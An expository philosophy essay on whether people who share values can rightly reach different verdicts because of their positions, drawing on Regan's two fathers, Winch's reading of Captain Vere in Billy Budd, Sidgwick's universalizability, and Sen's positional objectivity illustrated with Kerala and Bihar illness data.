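# Whether Shared Values Settle What to Do When People Stand in Different Positions

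## The question and the ideas it needs

When two people disagree about what someone ought to do, they usually disagree about the facts or about what matters. They might disagree about whether a friend would discover a lie meant to spare her pain, or about whether honesty matters more than kindness. Some philosophers have described a less familiar possibility, in which two people agree about everything of value in a situation but reach different conclusions about what they ought to do, without either making a mistake. The problem belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and whether they can be true.

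Could two people face the same situation, acknowledge that the values in it are the same for both of them, and yet reach different all-things-considered judgements about what they ought to do? An all-things-considered judgement is the verdict a person reaches after weighing every relevant consideration. Peter Winch raised the question in 1965 through Captain Vere, the naval commander in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Alan Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, gave it the form that later sections take up. The answer matters for advice and delegation. If shared values settle the verdict, someone who shares my values can decide on my behalf, so long as neither of us makes a mistake. If they do not, I also need to know what position that person is in.

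### Why the answer seems to be no

Thomas begins from the view that such a case is impossible. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. The values in a situation, with their relative weights, determine what a person facing it ought to do, all things considered.
2. Two people who face the same situation face the same values, with the same weights.
3. So the same verdict is correct for both.
4. If they reach different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong.

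There is good reason to accept Step 1. Someone who says that two cases are alike in every respect that matters, but that we ought to act in the first and refrain in the second, owes an explanation, and it is hard to see what it could be. The premise must also include the weights people give their values. Two people who both care about mercy and discipline but rank them in opposite orders do not have the same evaluative standard, so it would not be puzzling if they reached different verdicts.

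Philosophers call this kind of dependence "supervenience". One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot change without a change in the second. Thomas distinguishes a weak claim, that reasons for action cannot change unless the weighted values change, from a strong one, that the values cannot change unless the reasons do. Other writers use the two labels differently. The argument above needs only the weak claim, but Thomas looks for an answer that remains available even if the strong claim is true.

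Step 1 can be read in two ways, one of which lets the verdict depend on a person's position. On the strict reading, the values fix one verdict for everybody. On the looser reading, they fix a verdict for each position a person might occupy in the situation, perhaps one for a child's father and another for a passer-by. The looser reading keeps most of what made step 1 attractive, since the verdict for anyone who stays in the same position still cannot change unless the values do. But step 3 no longer follows without the further premise that the two people stand in the same position.

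A defender of the argument might reply that people in different positions are not in the same situation, so Thomas's question never arises. Whether to count a person's position as part of the situation is partly a choice of words, but anyone who does so has already granted that the values alone do not settle what that person ought to do.

### Sharing a ranking and sharing a rule

"Sharing values" is ambiguous, as an example from Donald Regan's *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983) shows. Regan was replying to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who had suggested that the same state of affairs may be better or worse depending on the position of the person evaluating it. In the example, Jones has a son, Tommy, and Smith has a son, John. Each father can help Tommy or John, but not both.

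Jones and Smith might rank outcomes the same way. They would then have the same objective function, a formula that gives better states of affairs higher scores. Suppose, for example, that help would bring Tommy 3 units of benefit and John 4, and that both men simply add up benefits. Both then score helping John higher, and each ought to help John, even though Jones is not John's father.

Or they might share the rule "help your own child", in which case Jones ought to help Tommy and Smith ought to help John.

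Many rules of this kind are less absolute. Suppose each father counts a benefit to his own son double. Jones then scores helping Tommy at 6 and helping John at 4, while Smith scores them at 3 and 8, so they still help different boys. If John stood to gain 7 units instead of 4, Jones would score helping him at 7 and would join Smith in doing so. With double weight, the fathers act differently only when each boy's possible benefit is less than twice the other's. Whether a shared rule of this kind leads to different acts therefore depends on how much each child stands to gain.

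Regan, although he opposes Sen, thinks the parental rule is consistent with universalizability, the requirement that what is right for one person be right for anyone in a relevantly similar situation. One might object that Jones and Smith face an identical choice but ought to do different things. That objection depends on describing the options as "help Tommy" and "help John". If we describe them as "help your own child" and "help the other child", both men ought to help their own.

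Redescription does not make every such theory universalizable. Regan imagines one on which Jones must highly value preserving wilderness, while Smith must ignore wilderness and highly value energy-intensive activities. If nothing about the two men explains why they should have these different aims, there may be no natural description under which they are doing the same thing, and the theory is not universalizable. Unlike being Tommy's father, merely being Jones is not an intelligible ground for a difference in aims.

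Adrian Piper (1987) states a related condition in *Moral Theory and Moral Alienation*. The propositions of a typical moral theory apply to everyone within their scope and contain no proper names or definite descriptions. "Help your own child" meets this condition, but "Help Tommy", which names someone, does not. Removing names is not enough, because someone could write a general description that happens to fit only Jones. Regan therefore asks for natural redescriptions, but he has no sharp test for what counts as natural and calls universalizability "at best a somewhat impressionistic notion". Regan's argument defends the parental rule against a charge of inconsistency, but it does not settle whether parents are right to favour their own children.

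### Agent-neutral and agent-relative values

The ranking that Jones and Smith might share is agent-neutral, and the parental rule is agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the terms to Derek Parfit, who called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. For Thomas Nagel, a reason is agent-relative if stating its general form requires referring back to the person who has it.

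The encyclopedia illustrates this with a telephone call. Suppose I have reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If what counts is that the call would make someone happy, I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger whom it would please equally, and the reason is agent-neutral. If it counts that she is my friend, the reason is agent-relative. In Nagel's notation, with *p* for a person and *A* for an act or event, the two principles are:

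- For all *p* and *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For all *p* and *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Both principles begin "for all *p*", so both are universal, but only the friendship principle has *p* again in its condition. Philosophers have often confused universality with agent-neutrality. The egoist principle "Everyone ought to do what is best for himself" shows that they are different, because it applies to everyone but gives each person a different aim.

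Two people can share an aim and rank outcomes the same way, yet have different things to do. Parfit noted that people with the same aim may be in different causal situations, so that one can promote it by an act the other cannot perform. If two people on a beach equally want a drowning child to survive but only one can swim, the swimmer ought to go in and the other ought to call for help. This is not paradoxical, and Parfit set such differences aside when he defined agent-relativity.

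The case of Jones and Smith is harder to explain if they share both the ranking and the rule. Regan thinks many parents share both. They would admit that a benefit to a neighbour's child is just as good as the same benefit to their own, yet they would help their own with a clear conscience. He bases this on reflection, not a survey, but the attitude is easy to recognise. If these parents are right, no difference in the value of the outcomes can explain why Jones should help one boy and Smith the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent theory of this kind by Löschke, on which all value is agent-neutral but the strength of a reason can depend on the perspective of the person who has it. Anyone who thinks that every difference in what people ought to do must come from a difference in value must say that these parents have misdescribed their own values or are wrong to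 favour their own children.

### Correctness without relativism

Thomas's question would be much less difficult if moral judgements could not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* defines cognitivism as the view that moral judgements are typically beliefs and can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes closer to desire or approval, and that moral sentences have no truth conditions in any substantial sense. A non-cognitivist can say that two people with the same information have taken up different practical attitudes, much as two diners may order different dishes. Thomas is a cognitivist and believes that people can have knowledge of values. He sees that his opponents could use the problem as evidence that moral judgements were never beliefs, and he wants to accept the different verdicts without giving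 up the claim that people have moral knowledge.

Relativism would be another easy answer. On one subjectivist view, to be right is to be approved of by the speaker or the speaker's society, so two speakers who approve of different acts could both be correct. Winch explicitly rejected the idea that thinking an act right makes it right for the person who thinks so, and Thomas follows him. On the view at issue, Jones can be wrong about what he ought to do. If he believes he should help John, and the parental rule is correct, his belief is false however sincerely he holds it.

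So Jones and Smith need not disagree about anything. "Jones ought to help Tommy" is true whether Jones or Smith says it, and so is "Smith ought to help John". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with what Nicholas Sturgeon called appraiser relativism, on which the truth of a single moral judgement can vary with the person who makes it. Agent-relative reasons vary with the person who would act. The fathers seem to contradict each other only when each says "I ought to help my son and not yours" and a listener forgets that "I" refers to someone different each time.

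### Impartial and impersonal reasons

Thomas also holds that moral reasons are impartial, and he thinks this is compatible with what was just said about parents. In his view, critics have confused the impartial with the impersonal. An impersonal reason leaves out a person's own relationships and projects, while an impartial reason may include them if a reasonable person could accept it from someone else. Thomas borrows this test from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that grounds moral reasons in considerations nobody could reasonably reject. "He is my son" can pass the test because the parent who says it can grant the same reason to every other parent. "He is my son, and your son does not count" fails because it denies other parents that reason.

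The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) also warns that the two words are not synonyms and that nobody is impartial without qualification. Bernard Gert defines a person as impartial in a certain respect and towards a certain group if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose by them. A professor on a hiring committee who has five children may be impartial among the candidates, and among her children in caring for them, while preferring her own children to other people's. Brad Hooker adds that people can impartially apply even a rule that requires partiality. For example, a rule may require parents to favour their own children. Someone who blames strangers for neglecting their children but excuses his friends for the same neglect applies that rule with bias.

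Not everyone will accept that personal considerations count for this much. In a 2023 work that the encyclopedia quotes, Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from a detached standpoint, but asks whether that standpoint should determine what we do, given that each of us has our own life to live. Someone who thinks it should will treat Jones's relation to Tommy as relevant only insofar as it affects how much good Jones can do.

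### What can differ between two positions

One can write the verdict as a function of two inputs:

verdict = *f*(standard, position)

The standard is the set of values and weights by which a person judges outcomes and acts, including any shared rules. The position is where that person stands towards the situation. To ask whether shared values settle what to do is to hold the standard fixed, vary the position, and see whether the verdict changes. If it never does, the strict reading of step 1 is correct. "Position" covers several things, however, and they need not vary together:

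- what a person can observe from where she is;
- what evidence she has, including what other people have told her;
- which person in the situation she is, for instance the one in danger or the one who is safe;
- whether she is the doer, who would perform the act, or an onlooker, who only judges or watches it;
- how she is related to the people whom the act would affect;
- what other people will do, since the best act for one person may depend on the acts of the rest.

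Differences in observation and evidence might disappear if the two people told each other everything they knew, but the other differences would remain. Even if Jones and Smith know every fact about both boys, including whose son each is, they still ought to help different children under the parental rule.

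## Captain Vere and Billy Budd

The difference between Jones and Smith is easy to see, since each is the father of a different boy. Peter Winch described a harder case, in which he could find no such difference between himself and Captain Vere, who sends a sailor to his death in Melville's story. Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and concluded that he himself ought to have refused. He also thought Vere had done the right thing.

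### The story

Melville set *Billy Budd, Foretopman* in 1797, when Britain was at war with revolutionary France and British sailors had just mutinied at Spithead and the Nore. A naval lieutenant presses Billy, a twenty-one-year-old merchant sailor, into service on the warship *Indomitable* (later editions call her the *Bellipotent*). The crew like Billy, but John Claggart, the master-at-arms who polices them, hates him. Billy's one defect is that he stammers under strong emotion and sometimes cannot speak at all.

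Claggart tells Vere that Billy is plotting mutiny. Vere doubts him and warns that false witnesses hang. He calls both men to his cabin and has Claggart repeat the charge to Billy's face. Billy cannot get a word out. Vere sees what is wrong, lays a hand on his shoulder and tells him to take his time, but the kindness makes Billy struggle harder to speak. Then Billy hits Claggart on the forehead, and Claggart dies.

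Vere announces the outcome before any court has met: "Struck dead by an angel of God. Yet the angel must hang!" He convenes a drumhead court (a summary court martial) and appoints the first lieutenant, the captain of marines and the sailing-master to it. He is the only witness, and Yoder points out in *Melville's Billy Budd and the Trials of Captain Vere* (2001) that he also presides and at times prosecutes. Billy tells the court that he bore Claggart no malice, did not mean to kill him, and would not have struck him if he could have spoken. Vere says he believes him.

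Nobody on the court thinks that Billy is a mutineer or that he meant to kill, so the officers hesitate to convict him. Vere voices their scruple by asking how they can condemn to a shameful death a man "innocent before God, and whom we feel to be so?" He says that he fully shares this feeling. But he argues that as the King's officers they gave up the freedom to act on their own judgement when they accepted their commissions, just as they fight in wars without being consulted. They are responsible for administering martial law, not for its harshness, and that law makes striking a superior in wartime a capital crime, whatever the striker intended. When the junior lieutenant asks whether they might convict Billy but reduce the penalty, Vere doubts that this would be lawful and adds that the crew would think their officers were afraid of them. The court convicts Billy, and at dawn he calls out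 "God bless Captain Vere!" before he is hanged from the yardarm.

### Sidgwick's principle

Winch used the story to argue against a principle of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick holds that if I judge an act to be right for myself, I implicitly judge it to be right for anyone else whose "nature and circumstances" do not differ from mine in any important respect. What is right may still vary from one person to another, but only if their natures or circumstances differ in a way we can regard as a reasonable ground for the variation. The mere fact that they are different people is not enough.

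Sidgwick thought that ethics differs from physics in what we accept without explanation. If we ask why one region of space contains more matter than the region next to it, a physicist can only describe some earlier arrangement, which needs explaining just as much. However far back we go, we have to accept some arrangement without an explanation. But in ethics, we do not accept without an explanation that an act is right for one person and wrong for another.

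Sidgwick thought the principle was useful mainly as a protection against self-deception. Someone who badly wants to do something can ask whether a similar person in similar circumstances ought to do it, and the act will often stop looking right. But he did not expect the test to settle disputes. Almost all conscientious people could sincerely want everyone to adopt the maxims they act on, yet they continually disagree about what each of them ought to do in a given situation. Vere could will that every officer enforce the law he has sworn to uphold, and an officer who refused to convict could will just as sincerely that nobody condemn a man he knows to be innocent. On Sidgwick's view, saying that both act rightly because both pass the test would destroy the distinction between being right and thinking oneself right.

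### What Winch claimed

Winch (1926–1997) was a British philosopher who worked largely in the tradition of Wittgenstein. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 1965 article, he complained that Sidgwick's thesis fails to separate importantly different kinds of moral judgement and, in particular, overlooks the judgement that someone about to act makes about what he himself ought to do.

Winch thought that Vere faced a conflict between two moral obligations, his military duty and the obligation not to condemn an innocent man. He took the military duty to be a moral demand on Vere, not merely a legal or prudential one. Winch thought that in Vere's place he would have seen himself as facing the same two obligations and would have appealed to nothing that Vere leaves out. But he would have found it morally impossible to condemn Billy, because Billy's innocence would have been too powerful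 for military duty to override. He did not mean that he would have lacked the nerve. For Vere, duty did override Billy's innocence, and Winch thought that Vere did what was right for him to do.

Put beside Sidgwick's principle, this gives four claims that cannot all be true, if "right" has the same sense throughout:

1. It was right for Vere to condemn Billy.
2. It would have been wrong for Winch, in Vere's place, to condemn Billy.
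3. No difference between the two men's natures or circumstances would have been a reasonable ground for a difference in what they ought to do.
4. Without such a difference, an act that is right for one person is right for the other.

Winch accepts claims 1 to 3 and gives up claim 4 for judgements of this kind. Most of his critics want to keep claim 4, so they have to reject one of the others or show that "right" changes its meaning from one claim to another.

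Winch thinks both men could be correct because, in a situation like Vere's, making the decision is itself a way of finding out what one ought to do. This differs from the usual view that a person works out what is right before deciding whether to do it. Part of what one finds out is about oneself. Vere finds that he can give Billy up to the law, while Winch would have found that he could not, and neither finding holds for everybody.

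Winch rejected relativism, although this sounds like it. In *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, Hertzberg thinks that critics who called Winch a relativist misread him. They were responding to his earlier work on the social sciences and on the Azande, an African people who relied on oracles and witchcraft, but that work still allows us to say that the Azande were wrong about many things. According to Hertzberg, Winch rejected the attempt to divide a judgement into a part that comes from the person judging and a part that comes from reality. We understand what someone is judging partly through her engagement with the situation, and her engagement partly through the situation.

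If that is correct, Vere's judgement can respond to the facts and still be inseparably his. But Winch also needs to explain how Vere could have been wrong. If Vere had convicted Billy to protect his career, or had mistaken fear for duty, he would have been wrong however sincerely he believed otherwise. It is less clear that Winch can allow for a captain who deliberates honestly, with no such fault, and is still mistaken. If Winch cannot, his position is closer to relativism than he wanted.

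*A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends Winch against the charge of relativism but blames part of the trouble on his ambiguous use of "moral rightness". Sidgwick had already distinguished two senses of the term that could produce this ambiguity. He calls an act subjectively wrong if the person doing it believes it is wrong, even if it is objectively right. Suppose condemning Billy was objectively right. Winch would still have acted subjectively wrongly by condemning him, because he believed it was wrong, but Vere would not. Claims 1 and 2 could then both be true without threatening claim 4.

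Sidgwick also explains why a person might overlook the ambiguity. When I am deciding what to do, I cannot distinguish what I believe to be right from what really is right; I can do that only when I consider somebody else. Winch would not accept this account of his case, because it implies that he or Vere had a false belief about what was objectively right. But he then has to explain what he means by calling both decisions right, beyond saying that both men were serious and sincere.

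### Did Vere act rightly?

Melville gives several reasons to doubt claim 1. The ship's surgeon thinks that Vere should confine Billy until they rejoin the squadron and then leave the case to the admiral, and the lieutenants seem to agree. Vere would have liked to wait, but he goes ahead because he fears that news of the killing will revive the mutinous feeling of the Nore. The surgeon wonders whether Vere has become unhinged, and Melville leaves readers to decide. David Wiggins criticises Winch for neglecting this side of the story, in which war can make a man like Vere dangerously mad in some respects while he remains sane in others.

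Yoder defends Vere against readers who see him as a tyrant. He thinks that many of them, especially since the 1960s, have brought their own distrust of authority to the story, and that Melville divided his sympathies evenly between the captain and the sailor. Yoder also describes a parallel that Melville mentions in the novella. In 1842 the captain of the American brig *Somers* hanged three men for plotting mutiny when the ship was only a few days from harbour. The main dispute afterwards was whether the plot had been serious and whether the safety of the ship had required him to act at once. An inquiry vindicated the captain.

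If Vere thinks that mercy would cause a mutiny on the *Indomitable* and Winch thinks that it would not, they disagree about a fact, which explains their different verdicts. Winch's case requires us to stipulate that the danger was as great as Vere believed and that keeping Billy in irons would not have averted it. A philosopher can stipulate this, but a reader who came to approve of Vere through Melville's telling might not approve of him in the stipulated case, or might do so for different reasons.

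Some scholars object to using the novella as evidence. Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, reports an exchange with Russell Weaver, who argues that the book contains many views of Vere's conduct and cannot support a single moral conclusion. Vaughan thinks this goes too far, because if nobody could draw anything from a literary work without distorting it, critics could only admire it in silence. The objection matters less to Winch's argument than it might seem, because he needs only a possible case, not a correct interpretation of Melville. It does mean he cannot rely on Melville's authority for the claim that Vere was right.

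Vere's own words also present a difficulty. He asks the officers whether, "occupying the position we do", private conscience should not yield to the military code. He does not say that he, being the man he is, has to convict. Vaughan notes that Vere's decision is therefore universalizable, as Vere believes that anyone in his position ought to make it. Vaughan also notes that Vere himself sees no dilemma.

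Lilian Alweiss draws a more general conclusion in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003). Winch had hoped to show that the principle of universalizability plays no part in cases like this one. She replies that his examples instead show that people face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to give them an answer. Vere's theory of his duty does give him an answer, though a terrible one.

If Vere's theory is correct, Winch would have been wrong to acquit. So Winch has to say that Vere did the right thing but was wrong to think any other officer would have had to do the same. That position is consistent, but it means Winch cannot cite Vere's own understanding of the decision to support his account.

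### Character as a relevant difference

Other critics reject claim 3. Sidgwick's principle allows for differences in people's natures as well as in their circumstances, and a man who finds it morally impossible to condemn Billy seems to differ in nature from a man who does not. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that it matters who the agent is. But, following Aurel Kolnai, he argues that this is no reason to give up universalizability. If a difference between two people is relevant to the situation, it can justify different judgements about them. A bystander can therefore say that Vere acted rightly while admitting that he would have acted otherwise in Vere's place.

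Winch could reply that his character would not have been among his reasons. In Vere's place he would have thought about Billy, not "I am a man who cannot condemn the innocent, so I ought to acquit." But a fact can affect what someone ought to do even if she is not thinking about it. A mother who feeds her crying child is thinking about the child's hunger, but the task falls to her rather than to a neighbour because she is the mother.

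Craig Taylor believes that most of Winch's critics have missed his central idea, that what a person ought to do may depend on what is morally possible for that person. He distinguishes a moral incapacity from other things people mean when they say "I can't". Suppose someone who has chosen a healthy way of life turns down a job writing about food at luxury resorts, saying he cannot abandon his principles. A friend might sensibly encourage him to take the job and suggest that he thinks too much about his health, but suggesting that Winch thinks too much about innocence would be a tasteless joke. The cases differ because different values explain each incapacity.

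The contrast is good, but Vere comes close to making the suggestion that Taylor finds tasteless. Whether or not he is right, he tells his officers in earnest that their concern for Billy's innocence is natural, that he shares it, and that they must overrule it.

Sincerely finding an act morally impossible does not always excuse a person from doing it, either. A captain might be willing to hang an ordinary sailor for striking an officer but find it morally impossible to hang a gentleman's son for the same offence. He might explain this by the respect due to birth, which he regards as a moral idea of the deepest kind. Few people would conclude that he ought to spare the gentleman's son and hang the others. To distinguish him from Winch, we have to judge that innocence deserves this weight and birth does not, and that judgement does not depend on anyone's character.

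Leo Zaibert argued in 2021 that Winch and Joseph Raz (discussed below) both introduce a relevant difference between the two men without acknowledging it. He concludes that the principle survives but has little content. It could lose its content if a person's nature includes whatever makes an act possible or impossible for him. Any two people who decide differently after weighing the same considerations would then differ in their natures, and the principle could never show that either was wrong. Sidgwick tried to prevent this by asking for a reasonable ground, but he did not say in general which grounds are reasonable. Regan faced much the same problem when he asked for natural redescriptions of an act.

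If the right verdict depends on the captain's character, Billy's life depends on which of two equally conscientious men commands the ship, even though Billy and what he did are the same in either case. It seems acceptable for the right choice to depend on character when the choice mainly affects the person making it. Two people with the same talents, for example, may properly choose different careers because of what each can do wholeheartedly. But a judge deciding whether another man will live has less room to let his own character affect the verdict, and Vere and his officers were sitting as judges.

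### When values leave the verdict open

Wiggins argues that values are plural and that conflicts between them may leave the verdict open. Perhaps justice to Billy and the safety of the ship have no common measure, so that neither option is better but the two are not exactly equal. A small change can help to test this. If the options were exactly equal, anything that made acquittal slightly safer, such as finding the squadron an hour's sail nearer, would make acquittal the better choice. If the officers could reasonably remain as torn as before, the options were not equal to begin with.

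If the verdict is open in this way, Vere may condemn Billy and Winch may refuse. Sidgwick could accept this, because anyone in Vere's position would be free to do either. The distinction between decisions and judgements, which appears in the title of Atwell's 1967 reply to Winch, also becomes important. "I will not condemn him" expresses a decision, and someone can make it without thinking that others should decide the same way. Vere and Winch could make opposite decisions while sharing the judgement that either is permissible.

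But Winch made the stronger claim that he himself would have been wrong to condemn Billy. If both courses are permissible, condemning Billy would not have been wrong for him, and claim 2 is false.

Raz's view partly restores it. He holds that a person's character can settle what he ought to do, but only in cases that impersonal reasons do not settle. Suppose that the reasons that apply to any captain leave both verdicts open. Winch's inability to abandon an innocent man could then make it true that he ought to refuse, and Vere's devotion to his duty could make it true that he ought to convict. This is close to what Winch wanted, but it covers fewer cases than his argument suggests.

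Samuel Guttenplan replies to Wiggins that there may be a single best verdict even when values are plural. A simple example supports him. Keeping a lunch appointment and saving a stranger from drowning are valuable in very different ways, and no unit measures both, yet nobody who passes a drowning man on the way to lunch should doubt what to do. The conflict in Vere's cabin is much closer, but the officers' hesitation does not show that there was no best verdict, since people also hesitate over questions that have a correct answer. Winch's case, in Raz's form, requires that the impersonal reasons really leave the matter open. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to execute a man one knows to be innocent will say that they did not.

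### Do Winch and Vere share their values?

Winch says that he would appeal only to considerations that Vere appeals to. But an evaluative standard also includes how much weight each consideration gets. Vere lets military duty override Billy's innocence and Winch does not, so the obvious explanation is that they weigh the same values differently. If so, they don't share an evaluative standard, and the case is not evidence about whether shared values settle what to do.

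The difficulty for this explanation is that Winch approves of what Vere did. Someone who thought that innocence outweighs military duty for anyone in that position ought to say that Vere acted wrongly. Winch treats innocence as decisive only in his own decision. (Thomas explains this by distinguishing doing an act from judging it from outside.) We might therefore say that both men share the rule "Do your duty, unless you find it morally impossible", which, like "help your own child", refers back to the person who follows it. This reading treats a man's character as part of his position. The case would then show that two people with the same standard can correctly reach different verdicts, and it would no longer be a counterexample to Sidgwick.

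Vere probably does not accept this rule, though. He tells the court that private conscience must yield to the code, and he makes no exception for officers whose consciences will not yield. If he accepted the rule, he should have told the captain of marines, the most troubled of the three, to consider whether he was able to convict. Instead, he tries to argue him out of his scruples. A more accommodating captain than Melville's might share the rule with Winch.

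Taylor suggests another possibility in discussing James Joyce's story *The Dead*. We may accept that someone else's judgement is right for him because it depends on values that we, being who we are, could never know or understand in quite the same way. If this is true of Vere, Winch can recognise the claims of military duty without understanding them as Vere does after living by them for years. Both judgements could then count as knowledge. But the two men would share their values only in part, so the case would again fail to show what happens when people share them completely.

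If, as Winch holds, people find out how much their values weigh with them in the act of deciding, two people may be unable to know beforehand whether they share a standard. They might agree about everything they could put into words and discover that they disagree about what matters most only when one of them has to decide. Anyone who lets another person decide for him because they share values would be relying on something that neither of them could have checked.

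The same point weakens Winch's evidence about himself. Vaughan values stories like this partly because they let readers take a moral stand of their own, but that is much easier to do as a reader than in Vere's cabin. If a man learns what is morally impossible for him only when he has to decide, Winch could predict that he would not have condemned Billy, but he could not know it. Vere's three officers felt the same scruple, yet they convicted Billy less than an hour and a half after he and Claggart entered the cabin.

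## The size of the moon and reported illness in Kerala

Winch's case requires that he and Vere would have known the same facts about Billy and the danger to the ship. People in different positions often know different facts, because they see different things and have learned to interpret them differently. In *Positional Objectivity* (1993), Amartya Sen argues that what a person observes can depend on her position without being merely her opinion. In *"Positional Views" as the Cornerstone of Sen's Idea of Justice* (2020), Baujard and Gilardone interpret his later theory of justice as built on this idea.

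### What anyone would see from there

From the earth, the sun and the moon look about the same size. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon, but it is also about 400 times as far away. The angle that a distant object takes up in someone's view is roughly its width divided by its distance:

- sun: 1,391,000 km ÷ 149,600,000 km ≈ 0.0093 radians, or 0.53 degrees
- moon: 3,474 km ÷ 384,400 km ≈ 0.0090 radians, or 0.52 degrees

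An astronaut halfway to the moon would see it about twice as wide as we do, while the sun would look almost unchanged. So "the sun and the moon look the same size" is true from the earth and false from the spacecraft. It does not matter who is looking, because if the astronaut changed places with someone on the ground, each would see what the other had seen.

Sen calls a claim positionally objective if other people would make the same observation from a similar position. A position, in the definition Baujard and Gilardone quote, consists of conditions that "(1) may influence observation, and (2) can apply to different persons". Besides location, these include being short-sighted or colour-blind, knowing a language, having a particular concept and being able to count. A colour-blind man who says two threads match is reporting what anyone with the same eyesight would see. But if he says it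 because he is tired of looking for thread, someone else with the same eyesight has no reason to agree.

Thomas Nagel described objectivity as a "view from nowhere". Sen replies that a view from a particular place can still be objective, as long as it does not depend on who is there.

The definition needs a limit on what counts as a condition. If "being tired of looking for thread" counted, the man's careless report would be positionally objective, because anyone equally tired and careless would say the same. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen therefore asks for general and "particularly non-mental" conditions. This helps, but he also counts having or lacking a concept, which is surely a mental condition. Like Regan with his natural redescriptions, Sen has no rule that excludes every artificial case.

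### Objective illusions

A positionally objective belief can be false. Suppose someone who knows nothing about optics sees that the sun and the moon look the same size and concludes that they are the same size. Other people who saw them from the same position and knew as little about optics would probably agree with her. Sen calls this an objective illusion, "a positionally objective belief that is, in fact, mistaken". The belief that the earth stands still is another example. Sen adapted the term from G. A. Cohen's work on Marx, but he does not restrict it to illusions caused by economic class.

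We can discover such mistakes by comparing what people observe from several positions and looking for an account that explains all their observations. Sen calls this trans-positional assessment. It is different from taking a vote. If a thousand people on the ground think the moon is as wide as the sun and one astronaut reports that it looked much wider from her spacecraft, her report still needs an explanation. Sen also stresses reflection, which can reveal this mistake without anyone leaving the earth. If two objects look the same size and are the same size, they must be equally far away, but during a solar eclipse the moon passes in front of the sun, so it must be closer and therefore smaller.

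After this correction, the sun and the moon still look the same size from the earth, and only the belief about their real sizes has to change. Sen's term "positionally objective" covers both the true claim about how they look and the false belief about how large they are, so a view can be positionally objective and still be false.

Sen also holds that a belief can be common in a society without being correct there. He imagines a society where most people believe that women are worse than men at mathematics. Women therefore get few chances to become engineers, so people rarely see a woman doing the work well. But living in that society is only part of each person's position. Some members know that women work as engineers elsewhere, or have heard critics of the local view, and this gives them reason to doubt it.

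### Kerala and Bihar

Sen's main practical example concerns health. *Health* (Sen 2002) contrasts a patient's "internal" view of her own health with the "external" view of doctors and pathologists. A good doctor would take an interest in both. Anthropologists had criticised the external view as distant and insensitive, and Sen accepts that patients know some things better than doctors, particularly what they feel. But he thinks governments can go badly wrong if they judge how healthy people are by asking them.

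Sen's evidence comes from comparing Indian states. Kerala, in the south, had a life expectancy of about 74 years, and nearly all its young people could read and write. Its people also reported far more illness than people in any other state. In Bihar, in the north, people lived shorter lives and had very poor schools and medical services, yet they reported the least illness. Sen found that reported illness rose with life expectancy almost without exception across the states. When he compared rates disease by disease, he found that Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. If we relied on what people reported, we would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

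Sen's explanation is that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising their own illnesses. People who have rarely seen a condition treated may think it is natural, as many people think stiffness is in old age. Perhaps anyone in Bihar with the same schooling and access to doctors would then say "I am not ill". If that statement were false, it would be an objective illusion.

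Sen's data were not ideal, because the life expectancy figures come from the mid-1990s, while those for reported illness come from the mid-1970s for India and the mid-1980s for the United States. More recent surveys show much the same contrast between Kerala and Bihar. In 2025, 39.7 per cent of people in Kerala said they had been ill in the previous fifteen days, compared with 9.9 per cent in Bihar and 13.1 per cent in India as a whole, according to Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*. The Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner of India put life expectancy at birth at 75.0 years in Kerala in its *SRS Based Abridged Life Tables 2016-20* (2022), and at 69.2 in Bihar in its *SRS Based Abridged Life Tables 2015-19* (2021).

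The pattern weakens when we include more states. The table combines the 2025 survey with life expectancies from the *Economic Survey 2025-26 Statistical Appendix*, except Kerala's, which comes from the life tables.

| State | Life expectancy at birth, 2019–23 (years) | People reporting illness, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 75.0 (2016–20) | 39.7 |
| Himachal Pradesh | 74.4 | 15.3 |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 74.4 | 13.6 |
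| Andhra Pradesh | 70.7 | 21.1 |
| Bihar | 69.3 | 9.9 |
| Assam | 68.6 | 14.4 |
| Chhattisgarh | 64.6 | 8.8 |

Chhattisgarh fits Sen's pattern well. Deccan Herald reported in *Indian women live 4 yrs longer than men* that both men and women there have the shortest life expectancy of any large state. People there also report even less illness than people in Bihar. But people in Assam live slightly shorter lives than people in Bihar and report more illness, and people in Himachal Pradesh live about as long as people in Kerala but are less than half as likely to report being ill.

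### Are Keralans really more ill?

Keralans might report more illness because they have more of it. Kerala has the highest share of elderly people in India, and diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease are common there. Age cannot explain all of the earlier pattern, since Sen says it also held when he compared people of the same age. But good medical care can also increase the number of sick people, because it keeps alive people with chronic diseases who would have died elsewhere. Reported illness doubled across India in thirty years (Down To Earth, *One in eight people in India are sick*, 2026), and some of that increase probably has the same cause.

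Life expectancy is also an imperfect guide to how ill adults are. In the official life tables, about 3.3 per cent of babies in Bihar died before their first birthday, compared with 0.9 per cent in Kerala. The two states' life expectancies differed by 5.8 years at birth but by 4.1 years at age one. Infant deaths therefore account for more than a quarter of the gap at birth, and they are weak evidence of whether adults in Bihar overlook their own illnesses.

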